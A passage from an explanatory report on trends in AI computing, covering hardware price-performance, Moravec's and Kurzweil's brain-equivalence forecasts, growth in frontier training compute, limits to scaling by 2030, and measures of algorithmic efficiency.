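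Progress did slow, but the twelve-year doubling time was probably an overestimate. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took into account new types of chips and cloud computing and found that costs had kept falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of about 2.5 years from data on 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. The analysis on Longterm Wiki gives 2.1 years.

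| Hardware and period | Doubling time | Wait for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1945–1980 (Nordhaus) | 22 months | 19 years |
| Computers, 1980–2006 (Nordhaus) | 13 months | 11 years |
| Processors, mid-2010s (Grace) | 43 months | 36 years |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2021 (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu) | 30 months | 25 years |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 21 months | 17 years |

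### The current rate and how it depends on the measure

The current rate for AI chips on Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, is a factor of 1.49 a year, or one doubling every 1.7 years.

Epoch AI calculates computation per dollar by adding up the computing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and dividing by the total spent on them, in 2025 dollars. This figure rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. The 90% interval for growth is 36% to 66% a year. At those rates, a thousandfold gain would take 14 to 22 years.

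Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. In Epoch AI's data, Blackwell chips accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. Over that year, the performance per dollar of any given chip barely changed. Once nearly all spending has moved to Blackwell, further growth has to come from the next generation or price cuts. A rate fitted to one such changeover is a weak basis for a 17-year projection. The rate also depends on the fitting method, since a line through only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year instead of 49%.

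The number format can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as an improvement. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations. The table, based on Nvidia's published specifications and the 5.5-fold rise in price, shows how much such choices can change the comparison between the P100 and the GB300.

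| What counts as performance | Gain, 2016–2025 | Gain per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit operations | about 8× | 1.5× | about 15 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 11× | 2× | 9 years |
| 16-bit operations | about 130× | 24× | 24 months |
| Operations weighted by bits | about 200× | 37× | 21 months |
| Operations in each chip's fastest format | about 800× | 146× | 15 months |

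The most relevant rate depends on the purpose. Nvidia stopped putting much effort into 32-bit arithmetic in its AI chips because customers had stopped using it for most of their work, so the first row understates progress for them. The last row compares 16-bit operations with 4-bit ones, which are too coarse for much of training. For training, the 16-bit and bit-weighted rows are the most relevant, and they nearly agree. Memory bandwidth matters more when a model generates text for a single user, because the chip must reread the model's parameters for every token.

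All the operation counts above are also peak speeds, which real programs don't reach. This wouldn't affect the growth rate if programs always reached the same share of the peak, but that share can change. Benchmarks avoid this problem, but their results depend on which programs they include. Nordhaus compared two suites of office programs on the same 30 computers over 11 months, and one showed improvement of 38% a year while the other showed 24%.

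Computation per dollar also depends on which prices are used. Epoch AI uses the purchase price of the chip alone, without the server. Rental prices include electricity, buildings, staff and the cloud company's profit, and they change with demand. For chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, Epoch AI counts what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e gives 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, about 2.6 times the average. The average is weighted by spending, so it mostly reflects Nvidia's prices. Adjusting for inflation makes a small difference over three years (growth is 45% a year without the adjustment) and a large one over decades, since $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 at the end of 2025.

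The price of AI services falls much faster than the price of computation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, halving every four to five months. That drop partly reflects better models and methods, so it can't be used as a measure of hardware price-performance, which takes more than four times as long to double.

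### Forecasts of a $1,000 brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Kurzweil both based forecasts on computation per dollar. They estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and predicted when $1,000 would buy a computer that could perform as many.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions per second. As a check, the paper compares this estimate with the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov with a thirtieth of that power, and suggests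 that Kasparov might use his brain for chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. The only support for that efficiency figure is that it makes the two numbers agree.

Kurzweil instead counted the brain's connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, lowers this to 10^16 for reproducing what the brain's regions do and gives 10^19 for simulating each neuron in detail.

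The last column below is a rough check against the RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that Nvidia launched in January 2025 at $1,999. The column counts ordinary 32-bit operations and adjusts each $1,000 for inflation. AI chips such as the GB300 perform far fewer of these operations per dollar.

| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Doubling time | Date for $1,000 | Share of the brain estimate that $1,000 bought in 2025 |
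|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | about 18 months | By 2030 | 14 times |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 12 months | 2020s | all of it |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | 14 months, falling to 11 | About 2023 | 1/210 |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* | 10^16 | 14 months, falling to 11 | About 2023 | 1/120 |

Moravec's hardware forecasts have done well. Grace (2015) found that computation cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s. Extending Moravec's graph to that year gives $1, which is close for an 18-year extrapolation. The RTX 5090 cost a little over $1,000 in 1998 money, and its peak is about 10^14 32-bit operations per second, which matches Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain. Hardware reached his 1988 target of 10^13 much earlier, in 2017 at the latest, when a $699 card passed it. The essayist Gwern (2026) calls the 1988 prediction "remarkably accurate".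 That is fair for the size of the trend, but the hardware arrived more than a decade before the predicted date.

Some of the success came from using a slower doubling rate than the one stated. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 magazine article, says that computer power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s and that personal computers would need to be a million times more powerful to match the brain. That is about 20 doublings, so doubling every year would have closed the gap by 2019. The article instead gives "about 30 or 40 years" at the present pace, which corresponds to doubling every 18 to 24 months.

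Kurzweil applied the fast rate and assumed that it would get faster. The formula in the 2001 essay starts from about 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2000 and reaches the brain estimate in late 2023. Kurzweil also expected the kind of calculation that brains do to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing, but the formula does not include that saving. One way to allow for part of it is to count every eight of Epoch AI's bit-operations as one calculation. Even on that generous count, the average AI chip at the end of 2025 fell short of the 2005 target by a factor of 34. At 1.49-fold growth a year, $1,000 would then reach the target around 2034.

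The error grows in the later steps of the argument. Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Near* predicts that the Singularity, a period of extremely rapid technological change, will come in 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, this date relies on $1,000 buying 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That billionfold increase in 10 to 15 years would require a doubling every four to six months. At the current rate, it would take 52 years.

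Errors in the brain estimate shift the predicted date more when growth is slower. At the current growth rate, a tenfold error shifts the date by 5.8 years, and the gap between Moravec's 10^13 and Kurzweil's 10^19 shifts it by about 35 years. Kurzweil, like Bostrom, had argued that even large errors would shift it by only "a relatively small number of years".

### Whether Moravec moved from 2010 to 2040

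In his 1988 book, Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would have the power of a brain in 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would in 2030. Both dates come from the same trend. The prices differ by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings, and 13 doublings in 20 years is one about every 18 months. Some accounts instead have Moravec predicting human-level AI for 2010 and later postponing it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky's 2021 essay in dialogue form, an imaginary Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts".

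Moravec's 2040 date is for a finished robot, "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being." A 1995 *Wired* interview in Elon University's archive of predictions already gives about 2040 for robots that outdo people at every job. The 2010 date is for a supercomputer, so the two dates refer to different machines.

On a like-for-like comparison, Moravec's hardware date barely moved. It was 2030 in the 1988 book and about 2030 again when Moravec (2004) looked back in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, because faster growth had offset a tenfold increase in the brain estimate. His date for humanlike performance slipped from 2028 to 2038, since Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, describes both the 1988 and the 1998 books as placing it forty years ahead. (He recalls the 1988 price there as $10,000.) Damien Broderick, a science-fiction writer, made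 the same comparison on a mailing list in 2000, and Yudkowsky replied that "it all balances out" because his own estimate had moved from 2030 to 2020 to 2010.

An earlier retreat was larger. Moravec recounts that in the 1970s the brain was estimated to perform 10^12 operations per second. A crash program to wire together a million microprocessors was supposed to reach that speed in about ten years for a few billion dollars, but no one funded it.

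### Is affordable hardware enough?

Even if $1,000 buys as much computation as a brain performs, someone still has to supply the program. Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come largely from scanning and copying the brain. Moravec thought programs would follow once researchers had the machines.

Moravec's best evidence is a comparison between chess and the rest of AI research. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers moved to ever cheaper computers, and the power available to a typical program stayed at about a million instructions per second. Progress was slow. But computer companies lent their best machines to chess for the publicity, and chess programs went from terrible to world champion. This suggests that a lack of computing power held back the rest of the field, whereas Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers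 lacked only the right programs. However, chess suits fast search unusually well, so the comparison doesn't show that more power would have been enough elsewhere. In a reply to critics, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies hosts, Moravec added that intuition needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as trillions of operations per second.

Moravec also said it would count against the premise if robots still lacked certain skills after they had enough computing power. The article predicted that by 2010 robots with 5 billion instructions per second, about the level of a lizard, would dust, take out the garbage and deliver packages. Ordinary laptops were well past that speed in 2010, but no such robot was on sale, so cheap hardware was not enough to produce the robots on schedule. That doesn't show that brains have an ability computers can't acquire, since better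 methods or more training could still supply the missing skills.

Moravec's most consequential mistake was about who would pay for the computing. He asked, "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human", and concluded that AI would have to wait for cheap machines. But a trained program can be copied, as he noted in the same paper. He even described factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would do the training and pass on the results. The 10,000-chip training run described earlier, with 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, would take about 11,000 years on a $1,000 machine with 10^14 FLOP/s, and about 11 years on Moravec's factory supercomputer. Companies do such runs in months by buying many more chips, so the date at which a brain's worth of computing costs $1,000 is a poor guide to when someone can afford to train a capable model.

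## Training compute

Training compute, the total FLOP that go into training one model, is the product of four factors:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × duration.

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so the run would have used about 10^26 FLOP at full speed. It used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies a utilization of 40%.

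The same total also follows from the budget:

training compute = money spent × computation per dollar.

The two forms agree because the price of a chip-hour cancels out. Spending is chips × duration × the price of a chip-hour, and computation per dollar is speed × utilization ÷ that price. Llama's run took 28 million chip-hours. If each cost $2, the run cost $55 million and a dollar bought about 7 × 10^17 FLOP.

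Training compute grows faster than price-performance when developers increase their spending on each run, and more slowly when they reduce it. AI research has gone through a long period of each.

### Thirty years at the same speed

Moravec traced the computers that AI laboratories used over four decades. In the 1960s, a machine that cost a few million dollars performed somewhat less than a million instructions per second (1 MIPS). In the early 1980s, many groups bought a Vax, which performed 1 MIPS and cost $100,000. A few years later, a Sun-3 workstation offered the same speed for about $10,000, and by 1990 a low-end personal computer did so for $1,000. Computation per dollar rose several-thousandfold, but spending on the computer behind each program fell by about as much, so the computing power available to each program stayed near 1 MIPS. Over the same 30 years, the power of computers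 in general grew 100,000-fold.

Moravec blames the stagnation mostly on money. Military funding shrank after the Vietnam War, and in the 1980s a growing number of research groups had to share what was left. Habit also contributed, since some researchers still felt that the early machines should have been powerful enough. After 1990 there was no cheaper class of machine to move to, and AI programs began to benefit from better hardware. The computing power available to them reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, doubling roughly every year.

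These flat decades can be consistent with the pre-2010 trend that Sevilla and colleagues found, because Moravec measured the speed of the machine, and training compute also depends on how long the machine runs. Doubling every 21 months would have multiplied training compute by about 100,000 between 1960 and 1990, while the machine speeds Moravec measured stayed flat. The smallest training run in Sevilla and colleagues' data used 3 × 10^4 operations, which would take a 1-MIPS computer a thirtieth of a second. The same computer could perform a billion times as many operations in a year.

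The samples also differ. Moravec described the ordinary laboratory program, which usually did no learning, whereas the 21-month figure comes from 19 learning systems that later counted as milestones. Nineteen systems over nearly six decades are thin evidence for any growth rate. Moravec's history is good evidence that AI researchers' access to computing stagnated, but it doesn't show that training compute did.

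### Estimates of growth since 2010

In the deep learning era, training compute has grown much faster than hardware has improved. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years would have produced a 7-fold increase. The original wording, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with Moore's law at 18 months, which would have produced a 12-fold increase. OpenAI later switched to the two-year version of Moore's law, which is also popular, but the difference between the two is small compared with 300,000-fold growth.

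Carey (2018) soon pointed out in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth this fast could not last. A 3.5-month doubling time means 10.8-fold growth a year. Even if price-performance had improved at today's 1.49-fold a year, costs would have needed to rise 7.2-fold a year, turning a $10 million run in 2018 into a $27 billion run in 2022. The figure remained in use after the trend ended. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser were still extrapolating costs from the 3.4-month doubling time in 2022, when they concluded that such growth was unsustainable and might already have slowed.

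How much growth had slowed depends on the compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 game-playing system at the end of OpenAI's graph. Alex Lyzhov, whose 2021 analysis Sevilla and colleagues summarize, found that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, it would have taken nearly 600 times as much. But Epoch AI's current table gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 300 times less than Lyzhov's comparison implies. On that figure, GPT-3 took almost 500 times as much compute. The gap between the estimates may come from whether they include the huge number of games AlphaGo Zero played against itself to generate training data.

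The slowdown remains when AlphaGo Zero is excluded. In the same table, the record for training compute doubled every 3.5 months between AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, and Google's translation system of September 2016. From that system to GPT-3, it doubled every 7.9 months.

Sevilla and colleagues explained the disagreement by splitting the models into two groups. For most models, training compute doubled every 5.7 months. In late 2015, large companies began to train models with 10 to 100 times as much compute, and for these the doubling time was 9.9 months. OpenAI's sample started before this jump and ended after it, so the jump looked like rapid growth. Lyzhov's sample started after the jump and showed almost no growth. However, the trend for large models rests on only 16 systems. The researchers picked them by intuition, later found a statistical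 criterion that fitted the choice, and said they were not confident in the distinction between the two groups.

Epoch AI has since replaced this split with its top-ten rule for frontier models. In its 2024 update, which used three times as much data, it recommended 4-fold to 5-fold a year as the summary of recent growth. It also confirmed that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggested, without confidence, that researchers could scale up early deep learning experiments quickly because these were small compared with the computing that companies already had. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, on this explanation, they needed large dedicated clusters.

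The table below starts from GPT-3 (May 2020, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP) and projects training compute to March 2023 at several of these rates. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Rate | Doubling time | Prediction for March 2023 | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 24 months | 8 × 10^23 | 25 times too low |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large models | 9.9 months | 3 × 10^24 | 6 times too low |
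| 4-fold a year | 6.0 months | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 times too low |
| 5-fold a year | 5.2 months | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.3 times too high |
| OpenAI, 2018 | 3.4 months | 2.8 × 10^26 | 14 times too high |

The comparison favors the two middle rates because the data behind them include GPT-4. Using only data from before June 2020, Epoch AI estimates growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Forecasts from these rates would have been too low and too high, respectively, by a factor of about three, but still much more accurate than forecasts from Moore's law or OpenAI's figure.

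### The present rate and its parts

According to Epoch AI, compute for the five largest language models by training compute is currently growing 5-fold a year, or doubling every 5.2 months. It has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020.

Most of that growth came from spending. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, doubling every 6.6 months, while price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, doubling every 21 months. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 76% of the growth and cheaper computation for 24%. If budgets had stayed at their 2020 level, training compute would have grown about 10-fold instead of 10,000-fold.

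Epoch AI finds that the training runs of frontier language models have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If cost means the price of chip time, it already includes run length, because a run that lasts 40% longer costs 40% more. Multiplying the other two factors by 1.4 would then count run length twice, giving 7.3-fold growth a year and a doubling time of 4.2 months. Run length is a separate factor only if cost means the purchase price of the cluster, in which case that price has to grow by 5 ÷ (1.49 × 1.4), or 2.4-fold a year, to account for the trend.

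The components also cover different years. The 1.49-fold figure for price-performance starts in 2023, whereas Epoch AI uses 1.35-fold in its analysis of run length. With the lower figure, costs would have to rise 3.7-fold a year to produce 5-fold growth in compute. Price-performance figures based on peak speed also leave out utilization. In the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year, but the interval included no change.

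The 5-fold rate is also better supported for the years up to early 2025 than for 2026, because developers have published little about their closed models since then. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the trend has continued, the largest run by December 2026 would be nearly ten times that size.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

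OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5, which was better at many tasks, in August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first model in the series to use less training compute than its predecessor.

Training a language model has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In post-training, developers refine it on selected examples and tasks. Until recently, most models got about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found techniques for reasoning models that made extra post-training far more useful. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and added about 2% to the total compute.

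In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, the developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, about a ninth of the original total. The tenfold cut in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

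OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training at that scale requires many experiments and specially prepared data, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model, and saw this as "a big disaster".

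Developers can save training compute this way only once. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach the same level in eight months. After that, keeping up the pace would require total training compute to grow almost 1,000-fold a year. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to return to its original trend, and predicted before GPT-6 came out that the model would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

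OpenAI's final training run shrank in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Experiments can use far more compute than final runs, and Epoch AI found that they used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. It is also unclear what to count as part of a run, since if a large model writes training text for a smaller one, some of the large model's compute arguably belongs in the smaller one's total.

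The best model is also not always among the largest. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models took less than three times as much compute as it did. That is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year, or a doubling time of at least 19 months. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat its competitors. The 5-fold rate therefore applies to the largest models, and a forecaster who uses it for the best models will overestimate how fast their compute has grown recently.

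Another common shortcut is to assume that each new GPT is trained with 100 times as much compute as the one before. This held up well until GPT-5, based on Epoch AI's figures for the first three models and the estimate above for GPT-4.

| Step | Increase in training compute | Time between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 106-fold | 8 months | 1.3 months |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 163-fold | 15 months | 2.1 months |
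| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | about 65-fold | 34 months | 5.6 months |

Training compute grew by roughly the same factor with each generation, but its doubling time quadrupled because the releases got further apart. A growth factor per generation can be converted to a yearly rate only if generations arrive at regular intervals. If compute grows 5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years.

### Chip stocks, chip sales and company budgets

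Several other compute totals have growth rates that look like rates for training compute.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's total computing power | 2023–2025 | about 4× | 6 months |
| Largest single data center | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| World stock of AI chips, by computing power | 2025 | about 3× | 7.6 months |
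| AI chips newly sold, by computing power | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

The two quantities easiest to confuse are the stock of chips and the sales that add to it. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that global AI computing capacity was doubling every 7 months. That October, Epoch AI reported that new capacity was doubling every 9 months. The October figure measures quarterly sales rather than the stock, so comparing it with the January figure doesn't show a slowdown.

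The stock has grown faster than sales because quarterly sales rose about 6-fold in 2023 from a low base. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world had bought AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, so about 13 million of those were bought that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million, a 2.7-fold increase. As long as sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth rate will also move toward 2.5-fold. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between Nvidia's chip generations.

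A company's compute can grow faster than the world's total as long as its share of that total can keep rising. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to the equivalent of 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100s. Computing power grew faster than electrical power because each new generation of chips performs more computation per watt. OpenAI uses these chips to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train models, so its total compute can grow at a different rate from the compute used in its largest training run. Spending on compute can also grow at a different rate. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that this spending was growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI.

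One training run still uses a small part of the world's chips. At 40% utilization, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, which is 0.7% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. So training compute can grow faster than the stock for some years, though not indefinitely.

### Limits on further growth

Run length will probably be the first factor to stop contributing to growth in training compute. A developer with a fixed deadline can wait for better chips and methods, but a later start leaves less time for training. Suppose that waiting improves the value of each hour of chip time at a continuous rate g, and that the developer can't upgrade once the run has started. The value of a run of length L is then proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3-fold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35),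 or 1.4 per year, and the best length is 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the inputs gives a range of 6 to 14 months.

On the trend since 2020, frontier runs would reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If everything else continued, training compute would then grow 3.6-fold a year and double every 6.5 months. (The 9.6 months calculated earlier used data from 2018 on, in which overall growth was slower and run length contributed more of it.)

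Developers could compensate by buying chips faster, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) already put the capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that this spending was on track to exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth in spending increasingly depends on borrowing.

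Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centers and Google-designed chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan. Most of the money depends on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chips. The $24 billion portion that Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest, while a junior portion without its support pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. The guarantees would protect lenders less in a general AI downturn, which would hurt the guarantors along with the borrowers.

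In the longer term, the size of the economy limits compute growth. Anthropic and OpenAI together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, so their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the stock does. Sustaining 4-fold growth would then require capital spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even if price-performance kept improving at its current rate. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach about $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 7% of today's gross world product. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

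Data centers also take time to build. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale one takes about 2.1 years, during which training compute grows 29-fold at the present rate. A company therefore has to commit to a site long before it has seen models near the size the site is built for. The delay also makes the near future easier to forecast. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens before then, the computing power of the largest data center will have doubled about every 11 months, compared with the 7 months that Epoch AI measured up to June 2026.

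### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI has made the most detailed case that growth can continue. In August 2024, it estimated that training runs of up to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would be technically feasible by 2030. It estimated each constraint separately.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
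| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in sequential steps | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power is the tightest constraint. Llama 3.1's cluster needed 27 megawatts, including cooling and supporting equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. However, Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to halve the power needed, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. The run would last about seven months, three times Llama's 72 days, which is within the economic limit on run length.

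A later projection is somewhat higher. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch AI's April 2025 estimate that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, 2 million chips and $200 billion. No existing industrial site uses that much power, so developers may have to spread a training run over several locations. A single company's total capacity could reach that level sooner. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI forecasts internally that its total capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

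Chip supply looks less restrictive than power. Epoch AI estimated that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for a single run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take about 22 million. That is slightly more than the world had bought by the end of 2025. If the stock only doubled each year, it would reach 320 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need about 7% of it. Manufacturers would have to keep expanding their output of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the two bottlenecks in 2024. Developers also need chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about 10-fold.

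The 2024 analysis covers what companies could build and leaves open whether they will pay for it. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on compute and data limits, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, which means it would double every 16 to 21 months. That is close to the 21-month doubling time of price-performance, the only large source of compute growth left once budgets stop rising and training runs stop getting longer.

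The two views differ most in when spending levels off. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's. If training compute grew 5-fold a year from July 2025, developers would reach that size in early 2029. If at the end of 2028 growth slowed to the rate at which price-performance improves, they would reach it in early 2030. If growth slowed to that rate at the end of 2027, they would reach it in 2033.

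## Algorithmic efficiency

A developer whose compute budget has stopped growing can still train better models by finding better methods. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed result. Efficiency doubles when the compute needed falls by half, so the doubling time of efficiency equals the halving time of the compute needed. The name is slightly misleading, because most measurements also include gains from better training data.

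Suppose a chart plots capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic axis. Models of different sizes built with the same methods lie roughly on a rising line, and better methods shift that line to the left. If the old methods need 10^24 FLOP to reach some score and the new ones need 10^23, the horizontal gap between the lines is a factor of ten. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain, since a developer using the old methods would need ten times the compute to reach the same score. The vertical gap at 10^24 FLOP is how much the new methods improve the score of a model trained with that much compute.

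If the line is

capability = k × ln(compute) + b,

then methods that raise b by Δb reduce the compute needed for any given score by a factor of e^(Δb/k). On a flatter line, the same improvement in scores counts as a larger gain, because matching it with compute alone would take more. The formula assumes that the old and new lines have the same slope. Some methods help more at larger scales, and then the gain depends on where on the chart one measures it.

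Researchers have estimated gains in algorithmic efficiency by retraining old and new models to the same target, fitting a scaling law that includes the date, and tracking the least compute anyone has used to reach a given level of performance. Their central estimates range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold a year.

### Retraining models to one target

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute it takes to match AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They retrained 15 popular models and counted the operations each needed before its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images. The best design of 2019, EfficientNet, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, a halving every 16 months. Most of the gain came from needing fewer passes through the training images. EfficientNet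 needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast started from the 16-month halving time and assumed slower progress.

The factor of 44 depends on training details. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping it there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold, or a halving every 17 months. For every model except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. This often made the newer models look two to four times as efficient. Other choices made the gain look smaller. The newer designs were meant for much higher accuracy than AlexNet's, and the copy of AlexNet started from better initial values than the original.

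Progress also differs between tasks. In English-to-French translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, a halving every 6 months. In Go, the compute needed for the same performance fell 8-fold in about a year, though one research group made most of that progress.

Measuring progress against a fixed target also leaves out any gain made before someone first reaches it. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet, because nobody tried. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought the 44-fold estimate might strongly understate progress in image recognition.

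Retraining lets the experimenter decide how much compute each method gets, so differences between companies can't distort the comparison. But it is practical only for targets that now take little compute to reach.

### Fitting a scaling law that includes the date

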